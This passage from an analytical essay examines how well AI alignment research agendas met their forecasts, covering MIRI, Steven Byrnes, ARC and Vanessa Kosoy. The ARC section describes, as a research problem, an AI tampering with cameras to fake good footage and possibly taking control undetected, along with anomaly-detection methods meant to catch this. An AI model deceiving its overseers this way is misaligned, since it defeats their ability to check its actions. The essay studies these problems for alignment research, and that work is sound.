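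| Problem area | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty and naturalized induction | 3 → 5 | 5 → 5 | 2 → 2 |
| Decision theory | 3 → 3 | 3 → 3 | 3 → 3 |
| Vingean reflection | 3 → 3 | 1 → 4 | 1 → 4 |
| Error tolerance | 3 → 1 | 3 → 1 | 1 → 2 |
| Value specification | 1 → 1 | 3 → 2 | 1 → 1 |

Garrabrant took over the forecasts for 2018 and rearranged the areas. "Embedded world-models" replaced the first row, "robust delegation" combined most of the last three, and "subsystem alignment" covered the risk that parts of an AI system pursue goals of their own. He later scored the results, which appear in MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019).

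| Problem area | 2018 |
|---|---|
| Embedded world-models | 3 → 1 |
| Decision theory | 3 → 2 |
| Robust delegation | 2 → 1 |
| Subsystem alignment | 2 → 2 |
| Other | 2 → 2 |

MIRI reached or beat the expected score in 14 of the 20 cases. The expected and actual scores both total 48, which gives no evidence that MIRI was too optimistic. Adding the scores is crude, because MIRI warned that three "limited" scores are not worth one "modest" one. But averaging suits these forecasts better than it would suit median dates, because Soares said that each number combined the chance of an important result with its likely size. A 2 could mean that he expected little but saw a small chance of something big.

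Half of this record is weak evidence, though. Soares wrote down his expectations for 2015 only in 2016, when he knew how 2015 had gone. He made the 2016 forecasts privately and published them that August in a strategy update (MIRI, 2016), where MIRI also mentioned that a sizable new result on logical uncertainty was nearly ready to announce, so the perfect match for logical uncertainty in 2016 shows little foresight. He promised to publish his forecasts early from then on, and in 2017 he did.

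The forecasts for 2017 and 2018 are better evidence. MIRI published both sets in the spring. Five of the ten forecasts were exactly right, two were too low and three were too high. Over the two years, the forecasts and the results both totaled 20, but only because MIRI did better than expected in 2017 and worse in 2018.

Forecasts can be right on average and still be of little use. Thirteen of the 20 forecasts cover an area that was also scored the year before. Repeating the earlier score would have missed by 12 points in total, and the researchers' forecasts missed by 14. That difference is too small to matter, but the researchers' detailed knowledge of the work apparently gave them no advantage over the simplest outside view. One can see why in Vingean reflection, where Soares again expected limited progress in 2017, after the surprise of 2016, and was again wrong by three points.

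MIRI was disappointed by its 2016 results in error tolerance and value specification, the areas it had planned to push hardest. Most of the work on its second agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, belonged to these areas. The agenda assumed that future AI would resemble present-day machine learning, and it was to occupy about half of MIRI's research effort. MIRI attributed the shortfall partly to the work still being very preliminary. Its researchers had also spent much of the year writing up results, which Soares called one of the main mistakes of 2016. He reduced his expectations for both areas from 3 to 1 in 2017. That year the researchers on the new agenda moved to other projects, and MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) explains that the agenda had proved less obviously tractable than the others. The agenda can't count as late because it never had a completion date.

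That review also shows how easily a record like this can mislead. For the combined category of robust delegation, it gives a 2016 forecast of 3 and a result of 4. Those figures are close, but the category combines one area that beat its forecast by three points with two that fell short, as MIRI itself had pointed out when it introduced the new categories. The review also gives the 2016 forecast for logical uncertainty as 3, but Soares's original post and two later ones give it as 5, the figure used in the table.

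The 2018 scores cover only public research, and MIRI kept more of its work private that year than Garrabrant had expected. Some of the apparent shortfall may be successful work that outsiders couldn't see. The scores also depend on which year Garrabrant assigned a result to. One proof on embedded world-models deserved a 2, but he counted it towards 2017 because researchers had found it that year and only written it up in 2018, so the area got a 1 for 2018.

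MIRI then stopped making these predictions, explaining that it couldn't predict what it would disclose in 2019. That is a reasonable objection to forecasting public results, but the public record ended after its worst year, just as MIRI was moving more effort into work that outsiders couldn't judge.

The scores may be unreliable because the forecasters graded themselves. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, had internal and outside reviewers look at some preliminary results that led to logical induction. Bensinger reported in the October 2016 session that the reviewers were unimpressed, though MIRI had given itself a 5 for its 2015 work on the same problem. He also reported that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson considered the finished theory important. The reviewers may have been too harsh, or the preliminary work may have looked better once people knew where it led.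 Either way, whether a result is "sizable" is more a matter of opinion than whether a program works.

### The research directions of 2017

Early in 2017 MIRI started exploratory projects and kept them private. It said it would decide that autumn how much effort to put into them. By then its researchers had come to think AGI was somewhat more likely to arrive before 2035, and they worried that some of their results might help others build it sooner.

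MIRI publicly outlined its research plans in November 2018 but withheld the technical details. In its most ambitious project, it looked for an alternative to gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks by repeatedly adjusting their internal numbers to reduce error. MIRI wanted a method that was as broadly useful but produced systems people could understand and direct. It also wanted to find parts of thinking that a machine could carry out transparently, and to test some of the deeper alignment problems in software. Much of this work was programming, so MIRI believed that good engineers could speed it up, whereas progress on agent foundations depended on a rare kind of mathematician.

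Soares thought it "very possible" that MIRI could clear up enough confusion before AGI arrived, and some of his colleagues hoped the work might eventually lead to ways to attack every basic alignment problem. The closest he came to estimating how long the work would take was saying that nobody involved expected the research "to die soon".

MIRI's reports became steadily more pessimistic. In May 2019 it wrote that the previous year's progress had met its high expectations but was significantly slower than it would like, partly because developing software is difficult. Without a schedule, outsiders can't tell how progress could be both. That December, MIRI still felt that it was making steady progress but was disappointed with the concrete results. A year later, Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed", meaning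 that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left to make it their main work.

None of these projects had a public milestone with a due date, so they are too vague to score. But the *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) says that MIRI had made less concrete progress than it expected. This is MIRI's plainest admission that it had been too optimistic, and it concerns the one large programme for which MIRI published no expected scores.

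MIRI didn't describe any of its earlier milestones as late. It called the main 2017 project a failure and had cut back the machine learning agenda because the work looked less tractable. In 2018, Garrabrant and his colleague Abram Demski had recast the 2014 problems as aspects of a single problem, how to describe good reasoning by an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. Work on that problem continued, and in 2020 Garrabrant published Cartesian frames, a theory in which the boundary between an agent and its surroundings depends on how one chooses to divide the situation.

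Some of the staff on the 2017 projects left, while others tried to rescue the work or looked for something new. MIRI considered supporting several approaches at once, or exploring for a while and then committing to one, but it ended up doing less alignment research. In its end-of-year update, MIRI (2024) recalls scaling back its research ambitions while it reconsidered its strategy in 2021 and 2022, and describes new teams for public communication and technical work on AI governance.

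### Working to a deadline

Soares gave slowness as one reason for stopping. He judged the work's pace against how soon he thought AGI might arrive and how hard he thought alignment was, not against a schedule. In his view, alignment researchers work under a deadline, so a project that moves too slowly is worth abandoning even if it might eventually succeed. A project can therefore be too slow by this standard even if it goes exactly as fast as its researchers predicted.

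Twenty years earlier, Yudkowsky had based a target date on an outside threat. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) proposed building an AI that could improve itself until it was smarter than people, with a target date of 2010 and preferably 2005. He described 2010 as the probable deadline for getting there before more destructive technologies, above all nanotechnology, and said explicitly that it was not the most likely date. He also proposed a Singularity Institute, which was founded in July 2000 and later became MIRI. A note added to the plan after the founding describes much of it as already obsolete, and no such AI existed by 2010.

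### Why it went slowly

Soares offered three possible explanations for the failure in 2020. He and his colleagues might have carried out the work badly, the problem might be inherently hard, or the underlying theory might be wrong. He didn't know which, and outsiders are less able to tell because MIRI never released the details. When MIRI adopted its policy of secrecy, it accepted that it would get less useful criticism from other researchers, but it expected to move faster overall because its own researchers could think more freely.

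Lack of money is an unlikely explanation. MIRI's yearly spending rose from $1.65 million in 2015 to a little over $7.4 million in 2020, although some of the 2020 total went on moving staff out of the city during the pandemic.

Critics had a different explanation, that MIRI was working on the wrong questions. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 despite "strong reservations" about the research. According to Bensinger, Open Philanthropy's advisers doubted that logical uncertainty, decision theory or Vingean reflection was likely to matter for safety. Wentworth later made a similar criticism in explaining why he expected to progress faster.

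The yearly scores give this criticism some support. Error tolerance and value specification are the areas closest to controlling an actual AI, and neither scored above 2 in any of the three years when MIRI rated them separately. All the 4s and 5s went to the more abstract areas. MIRI replied that the abstract problems might have to come first. In its review of 2015, it suggested that researchers might need a better theory of logical uncertainty before they could properly describe an AI that accepts correction. It got that theory in 2016, but the score for error tolerance rose only from 1 to 2 the following year.

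If MIRI was asking the wrong questions, that would explain why good answers didn't add up to a solution, but not why answers would be slow, and logical induction came quickly. The criticism may also apply to the 2017 projects, though outsiders never saw those in detail. Soares had said they approached the same sort of problem from new angles, and that anyone unexcited by logical induction probably wouldn't like them either. His third possible explanation, a flaw in the theory, is close to what the critics had said, but in 2020 he still had some hope that the theory could be saved.

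## Steven Byrnes's yearly reviews, 2022 to 2025

Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who works at the nonprofit Astera Institute, reviewed his research in December 2022, in December 2024 and at the end of 2025. In them, he gave a completion date for only one piece of work, a journal paper that he expected to write in the spring of 2025, and he apparently didn't finish it that year. Otherwise he said what he would spend his time on, and mostly did it, but didn't say when he expected an answer.

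### What the agenda is

Byrnes is preparing for a kind of AGI that nobody has built. He thinks that human intelligence depends on one powerful learning algorithm centred on the cortex, and that someone will eventually work out how it works or reinvent it. An AI of this kind would learn by reinforcement, guided by a "reward function", the part of its code that determines what counts as good. People have something similar in their innate drives, which make food pleasant when they are hungry and pain unpleasant. Byrnes thinks these drives are mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem. Some are social and give rise to compassion, friendship and a sense of fairness, but also to spite. If he could write these social drives as pseudocode, AI developers might be able to adapt the better ones for a machine.

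The cortex learns its concepts from experience, so they come without labels that an innate drive could refer to. In Byrnes's example, Jun tells you that Xiu thinks you're cute. You would feel quite differently if Jun had told you that Fang does, although your brain builds both thoughts from nearly the same parts. Something must connect the innate reaction to the right learned thought. Byrnes had been stuck on this problem since he took up neuroscience in 2019.

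### The plans and what became of them

For 2023, Byrnes expected to divide his time much as he had in the second half of 2022, when he spent roughly 45% of his working hours on social instincts, 45% on other research and 10% on outreach. In his later plans, he listed questions instead of percentages. The table lists the main items from all three plans.

| Planned item | Planned | Time attached | What happened |
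|---|---|---|---|
| Work out how social instincts operate | December 2022 | None | He published a sketch of an answer in November 2024 |
| Follow up a post on defending the world against out-of-control AGI | December 2022 | None | He gave up for now in 2025 |
| Think more about how to train a brain-like AGI | December 2022 | None | He included it again in the plans for 2025 and 2026 |
| Apply the neuroscience to alignment | December 2024 | From the start of 2025 | He did so all year and continued in 2026 |
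| Then return to neuroscience | December 2024 | During 2025, by implication | He mostly postponed it |
| Turn some blog posts into a journal paper | December 2024 | Spring 2025 | He doesn't mention it in the next review |
| Work out how an AGI with human-like social instincts would behave | End of 2025 | A start in 2026 | He published partial answers in 2026 |
| Work out whether an AGI would keep good desires as it learns | End of 2025 | More work in 2026 | He reached a tentative view in 2026 |

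Only the journal paper is definite enough to score, and it counts as dropped. Byrnes had said "probably", and the paper was outreach, so the miss is weak evidence about his research. He might have finished it without saying so, but at the end of 2025 he listed even converting his introductory blog series into a PDF as outreach for the year, so he would probably have listed a journal paper too. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026) may be a late form of the same project. It is a preprint version of his 2024 sketch, and he was still revising it in May 2026.

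Byrnes had hoped to explain in the follow-up post how readers' comments on the original had changed his mind, but after three years the plan had disappeared. He returned to the subject in 2025 as part of his work on competing AGIs, which he then abandoned, and said he had gone back and forth many times on whether to change the old post. In December 2022 he also wondered whether to raise an AGI in virtual reality or in a robot body. Two years later he was still asking what the training environment should look like, and his plan for 2026 includes outline code for one.

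Byrnes published no review for 2023. He wrote that he guessed he had skipped it, and gave no reason. *My work on Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) safety*, his selection of highlights, lists 25 posts from that year, including a theory of laughter that he later called a simpler example of the kind of progress he wanted on social instincts. But he had no comparable account of any social instinct, and he didn't have a promising guess about one until late in the year. If he had written a review that December, he would have had to report that a year of work had not yet solved his main problem. He did review 2025, which he found much harder, so he doesn't seem to report only the good years.

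### Five years to a sketch

At the end of 2022, Byrnes planned to solve the problem by inventing plausible mechanisms, reading what neuroscientists knew about the relevant brain areas, and trying to match the two. If several theories still fitted, he would look for experiments to decide between them. So far he had mostly been reading. He felt he was making steady progress but saw a decent chance of hitting roadblocks, and he suspected that the experiments he would need were impossible to do on people.

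He already had a vague idea, which he calls "transient empathetic simulation". In it, you briefly simulate what another person is feeling, and an innate drive reacts to the simulation. But he couldn't name an instinct that worked this way and made sense both in everyday life and in evolution, and he didn't understand how the brain could do it.

The guess he made in late 2023 gave him a first example, an innate drive to feel liked or admired. He then realized he was confused about social status, and spent part of early 2024 sorting that out and replacing an earlier post he now thought flawed. He spent the rest of the year following leads in neuroscience. Many were mostly dead ends, but one became an eight-part series on how people understand their own minds. In November he published *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), which proposes a mechanism for the drive to feel admired and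 for compassion and spite. He was surprised to find that compassion and spite were related.

In the 2024 edition of *My AGI safety research*, Byrnes called 2024 a "banner year". Getting from the question to a sketch of an answer had taken him about five years, although he began as a hobbyist and spent nearly all his working time in early 2022 writing an introduction to the field. None of his reviews compares those years with how long he had expected to need. He calls the result years in the making and the route to it "a hell of a journey", which suggests that the work was hard but not that it was late. The answer is still a hypothesis with many hazy details, and he warned that he might reach a dead end because nobody has measured most of the hundreds of small cell groups in the hypothalamus and brainstem.

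### Wading through mud

For 2025, Byrnes planned to use what he had learned to think about what reward function a brain-like AGI should have, how to train and test the AGI, and what its developers should do with it. He did this work, but he compared his research in 2024 to zipping down a street and his research in 2025 to wading through waist-deep mud.

In the 2025 edition of *My AGI safety research*, Byrnes gives three reasons why he finds neuroscience easier than alignment. Neuroscience already has plenty of experimental evidence, whereas nobody can experiment on brain-like AGI because it doesn't exist. Its questions certainly have answers, because the brain does somehow produce compassion, but the alignment problem may have no solution. And his confusions about neuroscience are small and isolated compared with what he thinks he understands, which isn't true of alignment, at least not yet.

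To keep his spirits up, Byrnes made a list of things he had learned since 2024, and it grew long. He had to completely rethink and rewrite two posts on social drives after a colleague found a critical mistake in an early draft.

Byrnes did not get visibly closer to a solution. Since at least 2022 he had been considering two possible approaches. Developers could give an AGI particular desires directly, such as wanting to obey the law, or they could give it a reward function inspired by human social instincts. At the end of 2025 he still had only these two ideas. He now saw them as points on one spectrum, but he thought the whole spectrum "stinks". He worried that directly chosen desires would not survive as the AGI learned new things, and that human-like instincts might produce decent behaviour only in something that runs at human speed and lives among people of roughly equal power.

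A researcher can therefore carry out his whole plan and still not know how far away the result is. He may even learn a great deal and end the year thinking it is further away, because he has found flaws in his best ideas.

### The revised plan for 2026

In 2026 Byrnes took up the next question on his list, which was what would happen if an AGI had something like human social instincts. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) contains most of what he worked out in four months. He concentrates on two drives. "Sympathy Reward" makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy. An AGI with only this drive might strap everyone to tables and drip heroin into them to make them happy. "Approval Reward" makes it pleasant when friends think well of you, and in people it develops into pride and a wish to live up to a self-image. Byrnes hopes that Approval Reward could restrain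 Sympathy Reward, but for a long time he was unsure whether it would still work in an AGI so powerful that nobody could catch it lying. He concluded that it could, but only if the AGI acquired its pride in the right way.

Byrnes's favourite proposal is an AGI that hates being confused, takes pride in finding out the truth, and tells people what it has found even when they don't want to hear it. He says he hates this plan and expects it to fail, but that the alternatives seem worse. He is still "very very far short" of his goal, which is a detailed plan with a list of its assumptions and a way to test each one.

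He then changed direction. After catching up on other tasks, he intended to study whether innate drives of different strengths could explain why people's personalities differ. He had thought of this as just a fun project, but now he wanted to know why some people care about the truth and others tell people what they want to hear, so that developers could build AGI that cares about the truth. At the end of August 2026, his three newest posts were on other subjects. He had also rewritten his introductory series, a task he hadn't listed in his plan for the year. The conclusion of *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* makes reward function design a research priority.

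The personality project resembles something he had planned in December 2024. He expected then to start 2025 with the big picture and eventually return to neuroscience, once he knew what he wanted from it for alignment. This was his plan for 2025, which implies that he expected the first stage to take less than a year. It took all of 2025 and at least four more months. He wrote three posts on social drives in 2025, but he also reported that his general break from neuroscience was dragging on. This is the closest his reviews come to an underestimate of research time, and it is easy to miss because he never gave the stage an end date.

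### Whether planning by activity avoids slippage

The best argument for a plan that says only what Byrnes will work on is that he can't honestly give a finishing date. Wentworth could estimate how many years *The Plan* would take because he thought his approach would probably work, but Byrnes isn't sure that a solution exists. If he thinks he probably won't ever find one, his median finishing date is never, and any year he named would be misleading.

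Planning activities rather than milestones also lets Byrnes pursue unplanned work that turns out to be useful. In January 2025 he spent a week on heritability out of curiosity, and by December he found that it had helped his alignment work a good deal. A researcher rushing to meet a milestone might have skipped that week. He can also predict his activities. He said he would move from neuroscience to alignment, and he kept at it through an unpleasant year, when easier and more satisfying work was available.

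However, Byrnes's work still has a deadline even if his plans don't give a date. He hopes that when researchers build a brain-like AGI and need a safe reward function, they will find a literature full of workable ideas. If they build it before those ideas are ready, his work will be too late. In his 2026 scenario they would have very little time at that point, because he assumes that other groups would build the same kind of AGI within two years at most, and perhaps within months. He and his funders therefore need some idea of whether the work is likely to be ready, and they can't get that from a list of activities. All three plans include the question of how to train an AGI, but without a date, nobody could have said that work was overdue.

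The second argument is a stronger criticism of the plans than of Byrnes's reviews as a whole. He admits that his best ideas may not work, and he says when he gives something up or has a bad year. Anyone who reads the reviews in order can see that the solution is not obviously getting closer, but they can't tell whether progress has been slower than he expected.

Byrnes could record his expectations without naming a finishing date, as MIRI did with its yearly scores. He already lists what he has learned. If he also wrote down each December how much he expected to learn and which of his doubts he hoped to settle, the next review could show whether he had been too optimistic. Without that record, readers can't tell whether the work in 2025 was harder than he expected.

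## Two mathematical agendas: the Alignment Research Center and Vanessa Kosoy

Much like Byrnes, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy give few dates for their work. But they state many of their problems mathematically, so outsiders can often tell which ones they have solved. In 2021, ARC set out to get an AI to report what it knows. By 2026, it could estimate the average output of neural networks with random weights, but it couldn't yet explain even the simplest trained ones. Kosoy and her collaborators have proved theorems about learning with incomplete knowledge, but her proposed method for aligning an AI was still a hypothesis in her 2023 status report.

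### Getting an AI to report what it knows

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI that predicts what cameras will show, and a planner that looks for actions whose predicted footage looks good. Some actions would tamper with the cameras so that they show happy people whatever is really happening. To predict that footage correctly, the AI has to take the tampering into account, so the information people need is inside the AI, and the problem is how to extract it.

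Rewarding the AI for true answers may not work, because people can only reward answers they can check. On those questions, an AI that describes what people would conclude from the footage does as well as one that reports what it knows. The two give different answers only when the footage is misleading, which is when people need the AI to report what it knows.

ARC described the report's main contribution as many possible approaches and a more precise discussion of why the problem is hard. The report therefore stated a problem and promised no solution that could arrive late. ARC rejects any algorithm if it can think of a plausible way for it to fail, so it can discard most ideas on paper. ARC says on its website that it expects to keep working on similar problems until it becomes more pessimistic about solving them or grows enough to branch out, but there is no date for either.

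### From explanations to estimates

ARC came to think that the way to find out what an AI knows is to explain its behavior. This approach rests on the "no-coincidence principle", the belief that every surprising mathematical fact has an explanation not much longer than the statement of the fact. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, gives twin primes as a central example. Nobody has proved that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, but a short argument suggests it. Near a large number n, about one number in ln n is prime. If n and n + 2 were prime independently of each other, the probability that both were prime would be about 1/(ln n)². The sum of these probabilities over all n is infinite, so the pairs should never run out.

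ARC calls arguments like this heuristic explanations. It wanted a formal language for them and an algorithm that would build an explanation for a neural network while developers trained it. No person would need to understand the explanation. A program would use it to estimate how often the network would do something catastrophic. The program might also detect when a good-looking result had come about in an abnormal way, a task ARC calls mechanistic anomaly detection. For example, a camera normally shows a diamond in a vault because the diamond is there, but if the AI has tampered with the camera, the same picture has a different cause.

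By the time Matolcsi left, ARC had made the general language a lower priority and was trying to explain small networks it had trained on tasks such as finding the second-largest number in a list. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* (2024) announced ARC's first empirical paper, which compared ways to estimate the probability of rare outputs.

In 2025 ARC chose a more definite target. It wants to estimate a network's average behaviour by analysing the network itself, and to do so at least as well as sampling, which means running the network on random inputs. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates why this might help. Suppose a catastrophe requires three things to happen at once, each with a probability of one in a million. Someone who understands the network well enough to know that the three are independent can estimate each probability separately, using about three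 million runs in total, and multiply them to get 10⁻¹⁸. Without that understanding, they would need about 10¹⁸ runs to observe a catastrophe.

ARC calls its target the matching sampling principle. Let M(c, x) be the network's output, where c is a randomly chosen question and x a random input. For any desired precision ε, there should be an estimator that satisfies

average over c of (estimate − true average)² ≤ ε² × average over c of the variance of M(c, x).

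The right-hand side is the expected squared error from sampling with 1/ε² runs. The estimator may take no longer than those runs, up to a constant factor. It also receives an explanation about as long as the network's list of parameters. In ARC's first version of the principle, the explanation could simply contain the answer, so ARC introduced c to require that one explanation help with many questions.

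The estimator must also be "mechanistic". ARC has no formal definition of this, but roughly it means never assuming that the inputs you haven't checked resemble the ones you have. Suppose a simple analysis predicts an average output of 0, but the network outputs 1 on each of the hundred inputs you try. Sampling gives an estimate of 1. If there are 2ⁿ possible inputs, a mechanistic estimator raises its estimate only to 100/2ⁿ, unless it has an explanation of why the other outputs should also be 1. This counterintuitive rule matters when a network behaves well on every test and badly elsewhere, because sampling would miss the bad behavior.

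### What ARC has delivered

ARC reported progress on three problems in 2025. The first was to find what fraction of all directions lie within 90 degrees of every direction in a randomly chosen set. ARC had an algorithm for this that competed with sampling. It also had one for random networks, supported by experiments and a sketch of a proof. That algorithm starts with summary statistics of the inputs, such as their means and correlations, and calculates the corresponding statistics for each layer through to the output. For two-layer networks with a trained second layer, ARC had only a partial solution.

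ARC hoped to have these results ready for publication "in the coming months". Its paper on random networks, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, appeared in May 2026. According to ARC's list of posts, the geometrical work, which ARC had started first, came out later. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (2026) presents that work as an interim update, along with related results on random logic problems and matrices. The estimate is too vague to score, because ARC was on time with both if "the coming months" means within a year, but late if it means within three months. The estimate also mostly covered checking and writing up results that ARC already had.

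ARC's wider plan has no schedule, so the only usable evidence is which parts have been completed and in what order. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), which gives one ARC researcher's personal view, lists five parts.

| Part of the plan | State in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Estimators that at least match sampling | They work for random networks |
| Ways to find the structure that training adds and pass it to the estimator | ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example |
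| Ways to handle real-world data | ARC has a list of technical questions but has hardly started on them |
| A definition of good behaviour to train towards | ARC has spent very little time on it recently and can't test ideas for years |
| Mechanistic anomaly detection (optional) | On the back burner, and nobody has stated it as a mathematical conjecture |

ARC has a substantial result on the first part only. Paul Christiano, who returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, writes in the comments on *Returning to ARC* (2026) that explaining the AlgZoo models, a collection of tiny networks, would be "a huge milestone", which confirms that ARC has a lot of work left. One reader replied that his own software already computes the models' accuracy exactly from their weights, but he keeps the code private, and Christiano hadn't confirmed the claim.

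### Whether each change of goal was progress or retreat

ARC's overall aim has stayed the same, but the immediate problem its researchers work on has changed several times. *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* (2024) describes the overall aim as designing AI systems that try to do what their operators want.

Turning the camera problem into a search for explanations was progress, because it suggested how a program might distinguish a guarded diamond from faked footage. But it didn't make the work easier. As a first step, ARC's plan needed a formal language for heuristic arguments, which Matolcsi thinks would be a revolutionary achievement in mathematics.

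ARC made a reasonable retreat when it switched from a universal language to small trained networks. A network that finds the second-largest number in a list doesn't depend on any facts about the outside world, so in principle everything about it has an explanation. But ARC still can't explain such networks, and has no result yet that makes up for the loss of generality.

When ARC decided to compete with sampling, it gained its first standard for deciding when an estimate was good enough, one that anyone can check by proof or experiment. But the decision was also a retreat, because knowing how often a network misbehaves isn't enough to determine whether a particular picture of a diamond is genuine. Christiano thinks the estimator could still help, by estimating the chance that something would look horribly wrong if people investigated. He admits that this fails if the AI takes control so cleverly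 that even an investigation would miss it. That case is close to the original problem from 2021, and ARC now gives low priority to the tool it had in mind for that problem.

Starting with random networks gave ARC working algorithms and lessons from building them. But a random network hasn't learned anything, so the estimator doesn't need an explanation of it, and finding explanations is the hard part. ARC argues, plausibly, that a mechanistic estimator that matches sampling on every network should do much better than sampling on highly structured ones, but this can only be tested on trained networks. ARC therefore looks fairly successful against its 2025 goals but still far from its 2021 goal.

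### Pace and odds

The ARC researcher who wrote *Competing with sampling* had not seen ARC make faster progress than it did in 2025 since first joining as an intern in 2022. This compares 2025 with earlier years, not with a forecast, so progress that year could still have fallen short of expectations.

ARC's researchers are more willing to give odds than dates. According to Matolcsi, his colleagues usually gave the ambitious version of the agenda a 10–20% chance of success, while he gave it about 0%. Christiano now gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. Success would mean that ARC can explain trained models automatically and efficiently, including those trained on real-world data, and can answer questions about them that sampling can't. The agenda assumes that everything a computer does has a good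 explanation, which Christiano thinks is very likely. It also assumes that finding the explanation isn't much harder than training the network, and he gives that less than even odds.

Different people gave the two figures and may have had different goals in mind, so the 10% doesn't necessarily mean that ARC has become less hopeful. Neither forecast is due yet. If the agenda fails, it will be hard to tell who was better calibrated, because everyone involved thought failure was the most likely outcome.

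Christiano's one rough timing forecast is that if ARC is going to fail, there is "a significant probability" it will find out within 6 to 12 months. The later end of that range falls in the second half of 2027, so this forecast is not yet due either. It will be hard to score, because he gave no numerical probability and it applies only if the agenda doesn't work. If ARC is still hopeful at the end of 2027, the agenda may be working, or its failure may be taking longer to discover.

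### Matolcsi's objections and ARC's replies

Matolcsi's main worry was that some of what a network does has no explanation inside the network. GPT-2, an early language model, follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text did. Researchers explaining the network have to accept this as a plain fact or include a good deal of American history in the explanation. But if they may also accept "the model behaves nicely whenever we ask it to" as a plain fact, they have explained nothing that matters for safety. Matolcsi saw no principled way to decide which facts can be left unexplained.

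He also saw no way to decide what to explain first. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has not connected the two. A search for good explanations might use all its compute rediscovering Newton's theory of gravity before it checked whether the model was deceiving anyone. ARC hoped to explain only what the model itself has learned, but Matolcsi never understood how to make that precise, or whether it makes sense.

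ARC wants to build its explanation throughout training, because the finished weights alone may not reveal how the network works. This also creates a practical problem. If a company was adapting a model it had trained years earlier, ARC would have missed the start of training. Matolcsi's impression was that ARC accepted that this could be fatal to its plans.

ARC supported Matolcsi in publishing the criticism, and one of its researchers replied in the comments. The researcher thought the best case for the agenda was a more modest goal, a theory of heuristic arguments good enough to apply convincingly to neural networks. Matolcsi answered that even this would probably require a way to handle facts like "Barack Obama". After thinking about it and discussing it with others, the researcher conceded that Matolcsi was "basically right" for any realistic use in alignment.

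A fuller reply came in 2026 from a researcher who had just returned to ARC, apparently Christiano. He writes that ARC no longer treats any fact about a pure computation as inexplicable. For example, ARC should be able to work out from a chess program how much losing its queen reduces its chance of winning, more accurately than by playing many games. Only facts about outside data, such as which name follows "Barack", have to come from observation. He also thinks ARC no longer needs to choose which parts of the network to explain. One explanation should cover everything the network has learned, and the estimator can work out the remaining details with more computing time.

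This reply answers the question of where to draw the line better than anything ARC had said in 2025, and it does so by promising more. The same researcher acknowledges that the changes make the agenda look much more ambitious and move the difficulty to its earlier steps, where ARC has no result for a trained network. He also says that ARC still has to choose which facts about the data to model. Matolcsi replied that he was no longer close enough to the work to engage.

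The two sides agree on a useful test. Matolcsi wrote that he would be "extremely impressed and surprised" by a single method that could explain several networks trained on different algorithmic tasks. Christiano's milestone, explaining the AlgZoo models, is much the same. Until ARC reaches it, Matolcsi's doubts about the rest of the plan are at least as well supported as ARC's replies.

Matolcsi also gives a small example of delay. Soon after joining ARC, he volunteered to write public explanations of its plans. He kept putting this off because he wanted to understand Christiano's views better first, and he finished only after leaving ARC, when he still didn't fully understand them. He blames himself for much of ARC's silence about its agenda in those years.

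### Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda

Kosoy studies how an agent can learn to act well in a world too complicated for it to model, and how it could learn what its user values. Learning theorists measure an agent's regret, the difference between the reward it receives and the reward it would have received by following the best policy from the start. A regret bound is a theorem that limits this difference, for instance by showing that the average regret per decision shrinks towards zero. Many such theorems assume that one of the agent's hypotheses is exactly true, but an agent much smaller than the world around it can't count on that.

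Kosoy's approach, called infra-Bayesianism, allows a hypothesis to describe only part of the world. Suppose every second digit in a sequence is 0, and the others come from a process far too complicated to model. An agent that considers only complete descriptions of the sequence may never find a true one. It can instead use the set K of all probability distributions in which every second digit is 0. It then chooses the policy π with the best guaranteed result:

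maximise over π the minimum over P in K of the expected reward under P.

If bets are optional and pay even odds, the agent will bet on every second digit and leave the others alone.

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy sets out the main problems, what she had learned about them and which directions looked promising. Byrnes and Wentworth reviewed a draft. Her summary gives no dates or probabilities for the problems, so again we can check only the order of the work and whether it was completed.

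The most direct attempt at alignment in the report is Physicalist Superimitation, a proposed method for building an AI that reliably learns its user's values and acts on them. It uses a version of infra-Bayesianism in which the agent treats itself as part of the physical universe rather than an outside observer. Kosoy describes the method as hypothesised. She previously called it PreDCA, so anyone searching her later work for the old name could easily conclude that she had dropped a milestone.

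The order of Kosoy's publications suggests a sequence of goals, although this is an inference and she did not announce one. *Learning-theoretic agenda reading list* includes her 2017 paper on incomplete models, which predict only part of the world. Moving from these models to agents that must act in the world was progress, because an AI has to make decisions as well as predictions. The 2023 proposal then added the user's values, which made the goal much more ambitious.

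Her later papers are about narrower problems. Kosoy and a co-author who writes as Diffractor proved regret bounds for agents whose models give a set of possible probabilities for each decision. Another paper proposes "ambiguous online learning", in which a learner may give several answers at once. The learner counts as correct if at least one answer is right and none is predictably wrong.

These papers advance the foundations but, for now, move away from the question of values. They develop the mathematics of partial knowledge, which the proposed method needs, but neither shows that an AI could identify what its user wants. This makes sense if theory has to come first, and in *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy*, Petillo presents Kosoy's case that safe AI at scale needs more theory. Kosoy has also spent time training other people to do this work, recording lectures in 2024 and offering a mentorship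 in January 2026. The foundations are further along than they were in 2023, but Physicalist Superimitation counts as unfinished.

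## Timaeus and its six-month plan for developmental interpretability

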